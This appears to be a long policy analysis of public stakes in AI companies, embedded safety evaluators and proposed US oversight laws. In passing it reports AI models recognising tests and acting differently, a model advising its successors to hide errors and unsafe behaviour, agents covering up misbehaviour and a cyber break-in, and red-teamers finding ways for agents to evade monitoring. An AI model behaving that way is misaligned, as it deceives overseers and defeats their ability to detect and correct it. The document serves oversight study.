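Sanders would avoid paying for the companies by taxing them in shares. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, introduced in June, would impose a one-time 50% tax on the stock of AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales, a threshold reported by Roll Call (2026). A company that paid with new shares would have to double its share count to give the public half. Companies such as Google would have to split off their AI businesses.

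Sanders has three reasons for the bill, according to People's Policy Project (2026), a left-wing think tank. First, everyone's writing and pictures went into training the models, so everyone should be paid. Second, voting shares would let the public steer the companies. Third, the returns could pay for dividends or public services. Sanders's summary of the bill, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, supports the first reason with Altman's own remark that the models learned from humanity's collective experience and knowledge.

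A tax isn't normally a taking, so the government would owe no compensation. The companies would probably argue that a tax of half their stock is really a taking, and courts have little precedent for such a tax.

#### Would it pay everyone $1,000?

Sanders expects the fund to be worth $7 trillion. According to his office's *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, a 5% annual dividend would give every American more than $1,000. These figures are consistent, since paying $1,000 to each of 340 million people would cost $340 billion a year, or 4.9% of $7 trillion.

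The source of the cash is less obvious. Half of OpenAI and Anthropic is worth about $1.43 trillion, only a fifth of the planned fund, and a 5% dividend on that stake would be $71 billion a year. A company has to pay the same dividend on every share of the same kind, so the two would have to pay out about $142 billion in total for the fund to receive $71 billion. That is more than their combined sales. OpenAI expects sales of $35 billion in 2026, and Anthropic's were running at a little over $80 billion a year in December. Both companies were also losing money in the latest quarter. Google and other profitable companies could pay more, but probably not 5% of their AI businesses' full value every year.

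The fund could sell shares to make the payments. If it sold 5% of its holding every year, its stake, and the public's votes with it, would fall from 50% to about 30% after ten years, however much the shares rose in price. A smaller dividend, or none for the first decade, would better serve the aim of control.

#### What would half the votes control?

A seven-member commission would vote the shares. The president would nominate its members from a bipartisan list drawn up by Congress, and the Senate would confirm them. With half the votes, the commission could block anything that needed a majority of shareholders, though it couldn't carry a vote without some support from other owners. But shareholders don't normally vote on a training run or a release. They elect directors, who appoint the managers who make those decisions. To stop a dangerous model within a week, the commission would need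 legal powers that ordinary shares don't give it.

Another possibility is a golden share, a single share that carries a veto over certain decisions. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim notes proposals for golden shares that would let governments act when public safety is at risk. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker in 2025. A golden share would cost almost nothing, and its veto could explicitly cover releases or training runs, but it would not give the government a share of the profits.

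#### OpenAI's offer and passive stakes

OpenAI's offer was much smaller, reportedly a 5% stake. The company first approached the White House about a government stake more than a year before the talks became public, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI could reportedly give 5% stake to US government* (2026), and Trump said in June that such a deal "could be a beautiful thing". A new public investment vehicle would hold the shares. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at the March valuation, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026), or $62.5 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Paying out 5% of the larger amount each year would give each American about $9.

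The stake would make the government a poor judge of OpenAI's safety. Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026) notes that officials would have a financial interest when deciding whether to limit a release. If blocking a model cut OpenAI's value by 10%, the public would lose about $6 billion. The conflict would be far larger under the Sanders plan, because a 10% fall across the industry would cost the fund $700 billion. His two AI bills would also conflict with each other. A long pause could easily reduce the value of AI companies, and voters would then see their payments shrink because of a safety measure.

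Kalash tries to deal with this by separating the owner from the regulator. A fund outside the ministries that regulate or buy AI would hold the shares, with its votes capped or suspended and no power over what a model may say. The companies would get no protection from antitrust or liability law and no promise of a rescue. He thinks a small stake on these terms could make AI companies more acceptable to the public, but warns that they might treat it as "political insurance". His rules would stop officials from running a company through its shares, but a government could still want the shares to go up. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, thinks Trump's interest in ownership would make George Orwell blush (Roytburg, 2026, *Billionaire Mike Bloomberg warns Trump’s AI ownership plan would make ‘George Orwell blush’*).

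Nathan Sanders and Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, think Bernie Sanders could reach his goals in better ways than public shareholding, though they don't reject it. They are right to separate the goals. A government can tax profits to get a share of the gains and pass a law to block dangerous models. Owning shares only partly achieves each goal, and the government's desire for income interferes with its control.

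### Could the state run a frontier laboratory?

Free-market critics such as Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute oppose state ownership on principle. The Business Times argues that bureaucracies are built for caution and accountability, and that a nationalised laboratory would probably make slower progress and produce less capable AI. For people who want slower progress, that is partly an advantage. The danger is that the laboratory would be slow at everything, including safety work and defence, while foreign developers catch up.

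Aschenbrenner thinks start-ups would do worse than the government in a crisis, though he doesn't claim the government would do well. He recalls that the physicist Enrico Fermi at first got only $6,000 for his research on chain reactions, after months of waiting, and that American officials initially ignored a British report that a bomb was inevitable. The government could also contract the work out, as it did when the University of California ran Los Alamos. A defence contractor or joint venture could run an AI project in the same way. Hammond worries that the government would probably damage the thing it was trying to control, and this risk would be lower under a contract than under a direct takeover.

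If the government bought an AI company, the researchers could still leave. Fortune expected Anthropic's listing to make the average employee worth more than $40 million, and a compulsory purchase at a fair price would turn employees' shares into cash. Most federal civil servants earn less than $200,000 a year. A contractor could pay more, but money may not be the main obstacle. Security clearances normally require US citizenship, which many leading AI researchers don't have. Other researchers object to military work. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire.

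Some people would join because it was a national project, as physicists did in 1942. This seems more likely after an attack or a catastrophe than in an ordinary year. If researchers left to start new companies, the government would have to deny them chips or get licensing laws passed, and it could do either without buying an AI company.

Nationalisation also can't recall open-weight models that developers have already published. Aschenbrenner replies that open models will trail the frontier by a couple of years because frontier training costs so much. If so, a government that took over the leading labs would still control the most dangerous systems. But the gap has sometimes been much smaller, as with DeepSeek-V3 in 2024. A government with a monopoly would have to assume that something close to its best model might soon be available to everyone, and use its lead to prepare defences.

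### Would a national project speed up the race?

*Against Aschenbrenner* argues that his prediction could help bring about the dangerous world it describes. If American leaders treat superintelligence as a weapon that China must not get first, China's leaders have every reason to do the same. A secret project would make this worse, because each side would have to guess at the other's progress and would tend to assume the worst. A military race might then replace the commercial one.

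People working on a large project come to want to finish it for its own sake, and its leaders rarely recommend stopping just before it succeeds. The history of the Manhattan Project gives some support for this. The project began because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany wasn't close, but the work continued, and Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist who left Los Alamos for that reason.

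Aschenbrenner argues that China will compete whatever America calls its project, and that only governments can end the competition, because companies can't sign treaties. He proposes an offer like the one behind the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in which other countries would share the benefits of superintelligence and give up trying to build their own. The US government could make such an offer without owning a laboratory, but it could more easily promise to keep American development within limits if it commanded all of that development.

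But his plan depends on America making the offer from a clear lead, and the project would spend its early years racing to get one. China would have to accept permanent inferiority in the most important military technology. It might prefer to sabotage American data centres, which Aschenbrenner also expects the project to guard against. A president could instead order the project only to match China's pace, or to stop at an agreed capability, but would have to keep those orders in place after the first report that China was ahead. Aschenbrenner imagines officials considering a three-month delay for safety when they learn that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. He leaves open what they should do, but most governments would probably not wait.

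## How auditors working inside a laboratory would do their job

Outsiders can find out what a laboratory is doing without taking it over if it lets them work inside. In his September essay, Amodei called for embedded evaluators with access much like an employee's. They would check that a company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its models and how it trained them. He described this as the key step for verifying any promise to slow down.

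### Why isn't it enough to test the finished model?

Until recently, outside testers often received a model only shortly before its release, when the company might already have been using it internally for months. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a misaligned model could start operating there without authorisation, or tamper with the training of its successor. Testing a model also reveals little about the company's procedures, such as whether it monitors all its agents and what staff do when one behaves strangely.

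A pre-release test could not have caught the July break-in, because OpenAI never meant to release the research model behind most of it. Evaluators working inside OpenAI might have noticed the warning signs that its staff overlooked, but only if they had more time to look than the staff did, or less reason to keep the work going.

Anton Leicht, who writes on AI policy, argues that governments should oversee the company itself. He thinks many of the worst risks come from decisions made inside the company, such as how to set up a training run, and that the time to intervene may come long before there is a product to test. He compares testing models alone to checking fireworks without asking whether the person about to light them is drunk. Under his plan, a few people from an outside organisation would always be on site. They would read the company's Slack messages and logs, ask executives for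 meetings, and be able to call a government official who could step in.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) also argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors should examine a company's hardware and decision-making as well as its models, because an auditor who looks at only one part can easily misjudge the whole.

Overseeing a company is harder than testing a model. Other people can repeat a test to check the result, but an evaluator who suspects managers of cutting corners may have only a few conversations as evidence. Evaluators can support their conclusions better by starting from specific claims.

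### An evaluator's work, step by step

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to prove each of a developer's safety claims right or wrong. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes its plan to attempt this at OpenAI. Six Apollo staff will spend four months looking for subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its developers' control over it or its successors. They will examine whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it.

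Auditors inside a laboratory would start by reading its internal material. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo will get relevant code and data, along with records of reinforcement learning that include the model's available reasoning and the rewards it received. Suppose a model often claimed to have checked its work when it hadn't, and the scoring program rewarded it anyway. Auditors could see from the records that training was teaching the model to lie. Apollo can also question checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved partway through training, to find out when the habit began.

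Evaluators then question the staff. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, it used internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. The people who do the work are the most likely to know whether a written policy is followed, and they can also mention problems that an evaluator would not have thought to ask about.

Evaluators also run their own experiments. METR has twice tried to defeat the systems that companies use to monitor their agents. According to METR's list of its work, one employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's monitoring and found several new weaknesses, in a test published in March. METR and Redwood Research attacked OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they found a way for agents to keep hundreds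 of their actions from being monitored. Such a flaw would also undermine the rest of an audit, because an evaluator who reads incomplete logs may conclude that nothing went wrong.

Finally, the evaluators write a report, which the company usually sees before the public does. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes one such arrangement, in which Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, controls the text but OpenAI can ask it to remove intellectual property and other confidential information. The complete version goes to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can take disputes over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the same committee. Leicht would also give evaluators a direct channel to the government.

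A report can go out of date quickly. If OpenAI finished models as often as Anthropic did between July and October, it would complete two or three during Apollo's four months. In May, METR (2026) published an original and an updated review of one Anthropic risk report, because it expected Anthropic to revise the text. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to lapse automatically once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance at intervals, look again after a new release or a serious incident, and use software to monitor whatever changes daily.

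### How much access, and how much assurance?

Anthropic has divided its outside evaluators into three tiers, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Those in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need the company's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can require redactions. The top tier adds employee-like access and so far includes only METR.

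These tiers describe what an evaluator may see and publish. Brundage and colleagues propose a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels (AALs), for how much confidence an audit justifies. They recommend AAL-1, which they described in January as the peak of current practice, as a baseline for all frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach AAL-2 soon, which would require auditors to see more confidential information, rely less on the company's own statements, and assess the company as a whole. Brundage and colleagues consider AAL-3 and AAL-4 infeasible for now. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

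Employee-like access would not be enough for AAL-4, because a company can deceive its employees too. If executives ran a secret project with another team on other machines, an evaluator in the safety department might never hear of it. To rule this out, auditors would have to account for all the company's computing power. Brundage and colleagues do say that auditors should see how it is allocated.

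Companies have some reason to be cautious, because an evaluator who works with several developers could carry one company's methods to another or be an easier target for thieves. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions such as approved devices, physical security keys and limits on which transcripts each researcher can read. But METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key that gave access to some public models earlier in the year, and had later probed its public systems. It believes they got nothing sensitive. Thieves would have more to gain once METR's staff knew how the next frontier model worked.

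### Bank examiners and nuclear inspectors

Amodei and Anthropic both compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. American regulators keep examiners permanently at the largest banks, where they have the legal power to inspect the books and question officers under oath. They can tell a bank to correct a problem and take formal action if it doesn't. Most of their findings stay confidential, partly because news of a weakness could start a run on the bank.

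Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that the comparison with banks works against Anthropic. Large banks get whole teams of examiners, he says, while METR's six people would spend most of their time just keeping up with the company's documents. His company sells security services, but he has a point. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, had about 65 examiners at JPMorgan Chase in 2012. The bank has far more employees than Anthropic, though, so the gap is smaller relative to company size.

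Those 65 examiners still missed JPMorgan's loss of about $6 billion in 2012 on a portfolio of complex credit trades. A Senate investigation found that the bank had left data about the portfolio out of its regular reports to the examiners. More examiners would not necessarily have helped if they all depended on the same reports.

Supervisors found many of the problems at Silicon Valley Bank but didn't get them fixed. Depositors withdrew $42 billion on 9 March 2023, and the bank failed the next day. At the time, the Federal Reserve had 31 unresolved findings against it, some about its ability to meet withdrawals and its exposure to rising interest rates. The Fed's own review concluded that supervisors hadn't grasped how serious the weaknesses were, and hadn't made the bank correct them quickly enough. Likewise, an AI company could train its next model before anyone acted on an evaluator's accurate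 report.

Nuclear inspection is closer to what Amodei promised. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) extended its resident inspector programme to all operating American plants after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and normally stations at least two inspectors at each site. Federal rules require the operator to give them "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees". The operator must also provide an office, and its staff must not warn colleagues that an inspector is coming. Inspectors visit the control room, read the logs and watch safety tests. The NRC moves them to another site after at most seven years so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect.

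Even these inspectors missed a serious defect at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. In March 2002, workers found that leaking acid had eaten through more than 15 centimetres of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner liner to hold in the pressure. The corrosion had gone on for years while inspectors worked at the site. The operator later admitted that employees had misled the NRC about the state of the lid. NRC staff had wanted the plant shut for inspection by the end of 2001, but the agency let it run until mid-February 2002.

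Evaluators at a laboratory can search digital records quickly and rerun experiments, which gives them some advantages over inspectors at a nuclear power station. But a reactor's design changes little over decades, so the NRC can train people to inspect it. A frontier laboratory may change its methods several times a year, so its evaluators have to be good researchers themselves, and few such people work outside the companies. Leicht considers METR excellent but warns against relying on a single organisation.

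Evaluators' familiarity with the companies they assess is a problem in both industries. Leicht thinks it helps at first, because safety teams would stop talking if a stranger from an intelligence agency joined their Slack channel. But he worries that evaluators who get on well with a company will be reluctant to criticise it, so he suggests rotating them.

### What METR could learn about the Hugging Face break-in

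On 26 August, METR published what it called a "brief independent investigation" of the break-in. It had enough evidence to study how the agents behaved, reasoned and worked together, which nobody could have learned by testing a finished model. Amodei cites the investigation when he describes the agents as a devoted collective, and Leicht points to the strategy and long-term planning it revealed.

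METR could see much less of the causes, because OpenAI asked it to examine only one week. That excluded most of the training that might explain the behaviour, and the weeks when OpenAI overlooked the warnings. METR could therefore give an independent account of the attack, but the public still depends mainly on OpenAI to explain why it happened. Leicht complains that evaluators who were invited in got six days, then had to explain what they hadn't been allowed to do.

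The test of OpenAI's monitoring that began on 21 July involved deeper access but less openness. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who could see internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI staff accompanied them on site, and they used OpenAI devices that never left the building. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. The evaluators couldn't disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed. OpenAI told them it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this.

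METR's position had still improved since its early work with GPT-4 and Claude. *Clarifying METR's auditing role* describes that work as informal pilots and research collaborations under non-disclosure agreements, which provided no meaningful oversight and should not be considered audits.

### Have the companies kept their promises since September?

Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators on 12 September, and Altman promised the same for OpenAI. Reuters later reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets.

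Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR researchers received company computers, office space and internal tools roughly equal to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) adds that employees may talk to the researchers as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk, except about a few protected subjects. Anthropic said that evaluators need expertise, independence, sufficient access and the freedom to publish.

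OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It named four organisations: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that California sued OpenAI the same week, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The table sets out three of the agreements. For OpenAI, it uses the evaluators' own terms, and for METR, it uses Anthropic's announcement.

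| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Ongoing, under Amodei's commitment | Four months | Six weeks from early December |
| What they can examine | Roughly what Anthropic's risk assessors can | Material on agreed claims, models and periods | A handful of models, selected alignment tests, transcripts and safety documents |
| What the company can withhold | Customer data, legally privileged material, model architecture | Material it considers infeasible or unsafe to share, or intellectual property | Any further access Transluce requests |
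| Limits on publication | Redactions in narrow, predefined categories | Redactions of confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Redactions, and no results on internal-only models |

Zvi Mowshowitz claimed in thezvi that the promise of employee-like access had not entirely survived "contact with reality". The evaluators' own accounts support this in OpenAI's case. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Apollo can approach only employees whom OpenAI has authorised, and if anyone else contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal Slack (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for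 embedded evaluation exist yet, that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

OpenAI also restricts what Apollo can do with the conversations it does have. Suppose an engineer mentioned that a monitor had been switched off for a weekend. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's explanation that it couldn't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo established it independently. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could say so and explain how the refusal limited its conclusions, which would at least warn readers that something was missing.

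The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious weakness, because covering models before release was one of the main reasons to put evaluators inside the laboratory. Transluce will have access to at least one such model. If Transluce found that the model deceived its developers, the board's committee would hear about it, but the public report could not include the finding. The same rule would have applied to the research model behind most of the July break-in.

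METR has more freedom in its planned study of OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, where it would set its own priorities and look for misbehaviour that the company's tests had missed. Goodfire, by contrast, will mainly help OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems during training, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the programme, since no one forced OpenAI to start it, but notes that the company presents it as meeting its commitments under the White House accord and doesn't mention Altman's stronger pledge.

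His claim is harder to sustain against Anthropic. Most employees of a large company can't read customer data or legal advice either, so the first two exclusions are compatible with employee-like access. Withholding the model's architecture matters more, because the architecture can affect how easy it is to monitor the model's reasoning. METR can publicly say whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing what was removed. Anthropic still removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful in its November review of the company's pace. METR may therefore learn a great deal while readers still have to trust its judgement.

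### When a model recognises a test

Models can often detect when someone is testing them. UA.News reports that earlier work by Apollo and OpenAI found that they may then behave differently. A model might recognise an artificial task, or it might have learned in training what examiners tend to look for. Good behaviour in tests may simply be what earned it rewards, so it doesn't need an elaborate plan to deceive anyone.

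This makes a pass much less informative than a failure. Suppose a model with bad aims misbehaves in half the tests it mistakes for real work, and in none of those it recognises. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it has a 5% chance of misbehaving in each one, and about a 36% chance of getting through 20 separate tests without misbehaving. If it never recognised a test, that second chance would be about one in a million. The most important number for an auditor to report alongside 20 clean results is therefore an estimate of how often the model recognised the tests.

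Embedded evaluators can partly get around this by studying what models do in ordinary internal work. An agent repairing a company's code has less reason to suspect a test, and its logs may cover thousands of hours. Evaluators can also read the model's reasoning for signs that it has noticed them. But OpenAI has published evidence that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving notes advising its future versions to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. In October METR warned that AI systems were starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour, and said companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as their most critical security systems.

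Researchers such as those at Goodfire can look for deception in a model's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes, though this work can't yet prove that a model has no bad aims. An honest evaluator could report that they had searched particular records with particular methods and found no subversion, but could not certify that the model would behave the same way if it could act unobserved.

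## Who employs the auditors and who can block a model

Transluce and the other evaluators at OpenAI can report a dangerous model but can't stop anyone from using it. Miranda Bogen, who runs the AI Governance Lab at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital-rights group, argues that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026).

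An auditing scheme has to settle who chooses and pays the auditors, who decides how safe a model must be, and who can keep an unsafe one from running. In the United States, AI companies mostly make the first two decisions. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on the companies' own tests or on assessors they have selected. The federal government sometimes makes the third, although Congress has never passed a law on how it should.

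### How federal review works now

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI security. It told agencies to develop a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to their frontier models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The order expressly doesn't authorise compulsory licensing. An earlier draft reportedly had a 90-day review, but the White House shelved that draft in May after Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, lobbied against it, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026).

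CAISI was already testing models by then. According to *LLMs on Lockdown* (Jordamøn, 2026), it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI on 5 May, after renegotiating older ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and reported that it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them of unreleased systems. In *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, Emma Hatheway (2026) criticised the White House's plans for more such testing, arguing that reviewing a model "without consequence" isn't meaningful oversight and that the companies under review shouldn't help design the process.

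After the Commerce Department's letter in June, Anthropic had to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. OpenAI made changes during talks with officials before a release in July. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) say in *The strongest AI bills yet*, an article in the newsletter Transformer, that a law requiring approval before release would "in effect" formalise the administration's current approach.

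This is a fair description of how the largest companies probably have to behave, but two cases don't show that every developer needs permission. A company could still release a model without showing it to the government first, though what happened to Anthropic in June is a good reason to ask for permission.

Informal approval mainly benefits the officials who give it. Companies can't look up the standard they have to meet or how long a decision may take, and it's unclear where they could appeal. The public doesn't learn why officials approved a model, and a new commerce secretary could drop the practice without telling anyone. A licensing law might therefore give companies some protection they lack now.

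Under the White House Accord of 29 September, companies hire their own auditors. The heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump. AP reports that it left room for later regulation, but a signatory that ignored the accord would break no law.

In October the White House announced a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). By early December the Force had given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI already have outside evaluators, so the deadline matters more for the others. A company that started looking on 4 December would have less than four weeks to find an auditor and agree on what the auditor could see. Most would probably settle for a narrow contract. Because the accord is voluntary,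 a company that missed the deadline would risk the administration's displeasure rather than a fine.

### The schemes compared

Three bills in Congress would replace these arrangements with law. The table compares them with current practice and with some other proposals and laws.

| Scheme | Who examines the models | Who sets the standard | Who can block a model | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
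| June executive order | Federal agencies, if the company agrees | No binding standard | Nobody, under the order itself | In force, voluntary |
| White House Accord | Auditors the company engages | Mostly the company | The company | Signed, voluntary |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the company | The government | The Commerce Secretary | House discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verifiers | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | The regulator, by refusing approval | Senate bill |
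| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verifiers | The company, with verifiers judging whether its rules are adequate | The Commerce Department | Revision of a House bill |
| American AI Security Act | The National Security Agency (NSA) | The NSA, under Commerce Department rules | The government, if it meets its deadline | House bill |
| Anthropic's October draft | Evaluators the company pays | The company, with a legal threshold for intervention | A federal judge | Not introduced |
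| California's November proposals | Monitors in the laboratories | The state | State officials, in an emergency | Recommendations |
| Illinois SB 315 | Independent auditors | Auditors check compliance | No approval needed | Audits begin in 2028 |
| EU AI Act | The company; the European Commission can also test | EU law | The European Commission | In force |

The SAFE, MONITOR and FRONTIER bills would all create a new regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ in how much of the work the regulator would do itself.

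#### SAFE: the government inspects

Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy released an outline of the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence Act on 19 November, and a discussion draft soon followed. Government evaluators would work inside the companies and test each model before the company used it internally and again before release. The companies would have to meet the government's safety standards. If a model still looked unacceptably dangerous, the Commerce Secretary could block it.

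The test before internal use is probably the draft's best feature, because it could have caught the unreleased research model behind most of the July break-in. The draft would also make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties, so Hugging Face would probably have had a strong claim against OpenAI. Jacobs said publicly that there would also be civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026)). Another clause would let CAISI limit how fast capabilities grow.

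SAFE is the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor. Republican support matters because Democrats will have 56 seats in the new Senate, according to Lau and colleagues, and most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster. Overriding a veto would take 67.

#### MONITOR: no release without approval

Senator Adam Schiff wrote in September that one of the most promising ideas was to put "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies (Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His MONITOR Act would go further and require approval before a company could release an advanced model. Independent organisations would test the models.

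A licence requirement keeps a model off the market until the regulator approves it, while a power to block lets the release go ahead unless the regulator objects. An understaffed regulator would therefore hold up safe models under a licence requirement, but miss dangerous ones if it had only a power to block.

Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler tried to find a middle course with the American AI Security Act, which they introduced on 10 November. Developers would give the NSA access to a model, and the agency would have 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine whether it could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The company would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the NSA missed its deadline, the company could go ahead, MeriTalk reports. This would protect companies from endless delay,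 but an administration that disliked regulation could let every deadline pass.

#### FRONTIER: the company writes the rules

The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June discussion draft, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it on 23 July. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte hasn't formally joined the new version. OpenAI backs the bill as introduced. It is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

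The July text sorts companies by size, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, an article in a conservative newsletter. Large developers would publish a safety framework, and independent auditors would check each year whether they had followed it. Only very large developers would also have to retain an independent verification organisation, licensed by the Commerce Department, to judge whether the framework was good enough. A company would count as very large if it had more than $5 billion in revenue and had spent at least $10 billion on AI development over three years. OpenAI qualifies easily, but a developer that built a frontier model cheaply would not have to retain a verification organisation.

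Suppose a company's framework allowed it to release a model that refused 90% of requests for help with a biological weapon. An ordinary auditor would check whether the model really refused 90%. Under FRONTIER, a verification organisation could say 90% was too low, though another might accept the same figure from a competitor. FRONTIER would still produce more useful information than the companies publish now. Under SAFE, the government could require every company to reach 99.9%.

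On 16 September, a coalition of advocacy groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, asked Senate leaders for the opposite in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They want the law to empower "the government, not AI companies" to set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory.

#### Anthropic's draft: ask a judge

Anthropic's draft, which Politico published in October, would make a model much harder to block. The government could act only against a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Evaluators who found such a risk would tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. The department could then ask a federal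 judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other part of the government could suspend it.

A judge would protect companies from an official with a grudge, an understandable concern after Anthropic's year with the Pentagon. But the July break-in fell far short of those thresholds, so officials who wanted to stop the agents' model afterwards would have had to convince a judge that something far worse was about to happen. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the draft might make it legally harder to prevent a dangerous release than it is today. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable", though weaker than FRONTIER. Amodei's outline of 30 November, as Common Dreams describes it, doesn't specify how much proof officials would need to block a model.

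### Eighteen months is a long time

The SAFE draft would let the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost as soon as it became law. Most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem.

Researchers often measure AI progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete, based on how long a skilled person would need to do them. The UK AI Security Institute (2026), in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, put the doubling time on one of METR's versions of this measure at 4.2 months. At one doubling every four months, 18 months would bring 4.5 doublings, or about 23-fold growth. If models could do eight hours' work when the bill passed, models 18 months later could do about 180 hours' work, which is more than a month at a normal job. This extrapolates a measured trend, which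 could easily slow down or speed up before then.

If Trump signed the bill in March 2027, most of it would not take effect until September 2028, about four months before his successor took office. In the meantime, Anthropic would finish about a dozen more models if it kept up its July-to-October pace.

Some delay is hard to avoid. In a response to OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits depend on methods that don't exist yet. CAISI would also have to hire staff and let companies comment on its rules, because a court might strike down a standard officials wrote in a few weeks.

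But evaluators don't need a finished standard to read logs and question staff. Congress could let them in within a month or two and leave the standards until later, when the evaluators' findings would improve them. Early access would also make the emergency power more useful. A secretary with no one inside the companies would depend on voluntary evaluators, whistleblowers and whatever the companies chose to report, and might hear about a dangerous model only after something had gone wrong.

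### What states and the EU already require

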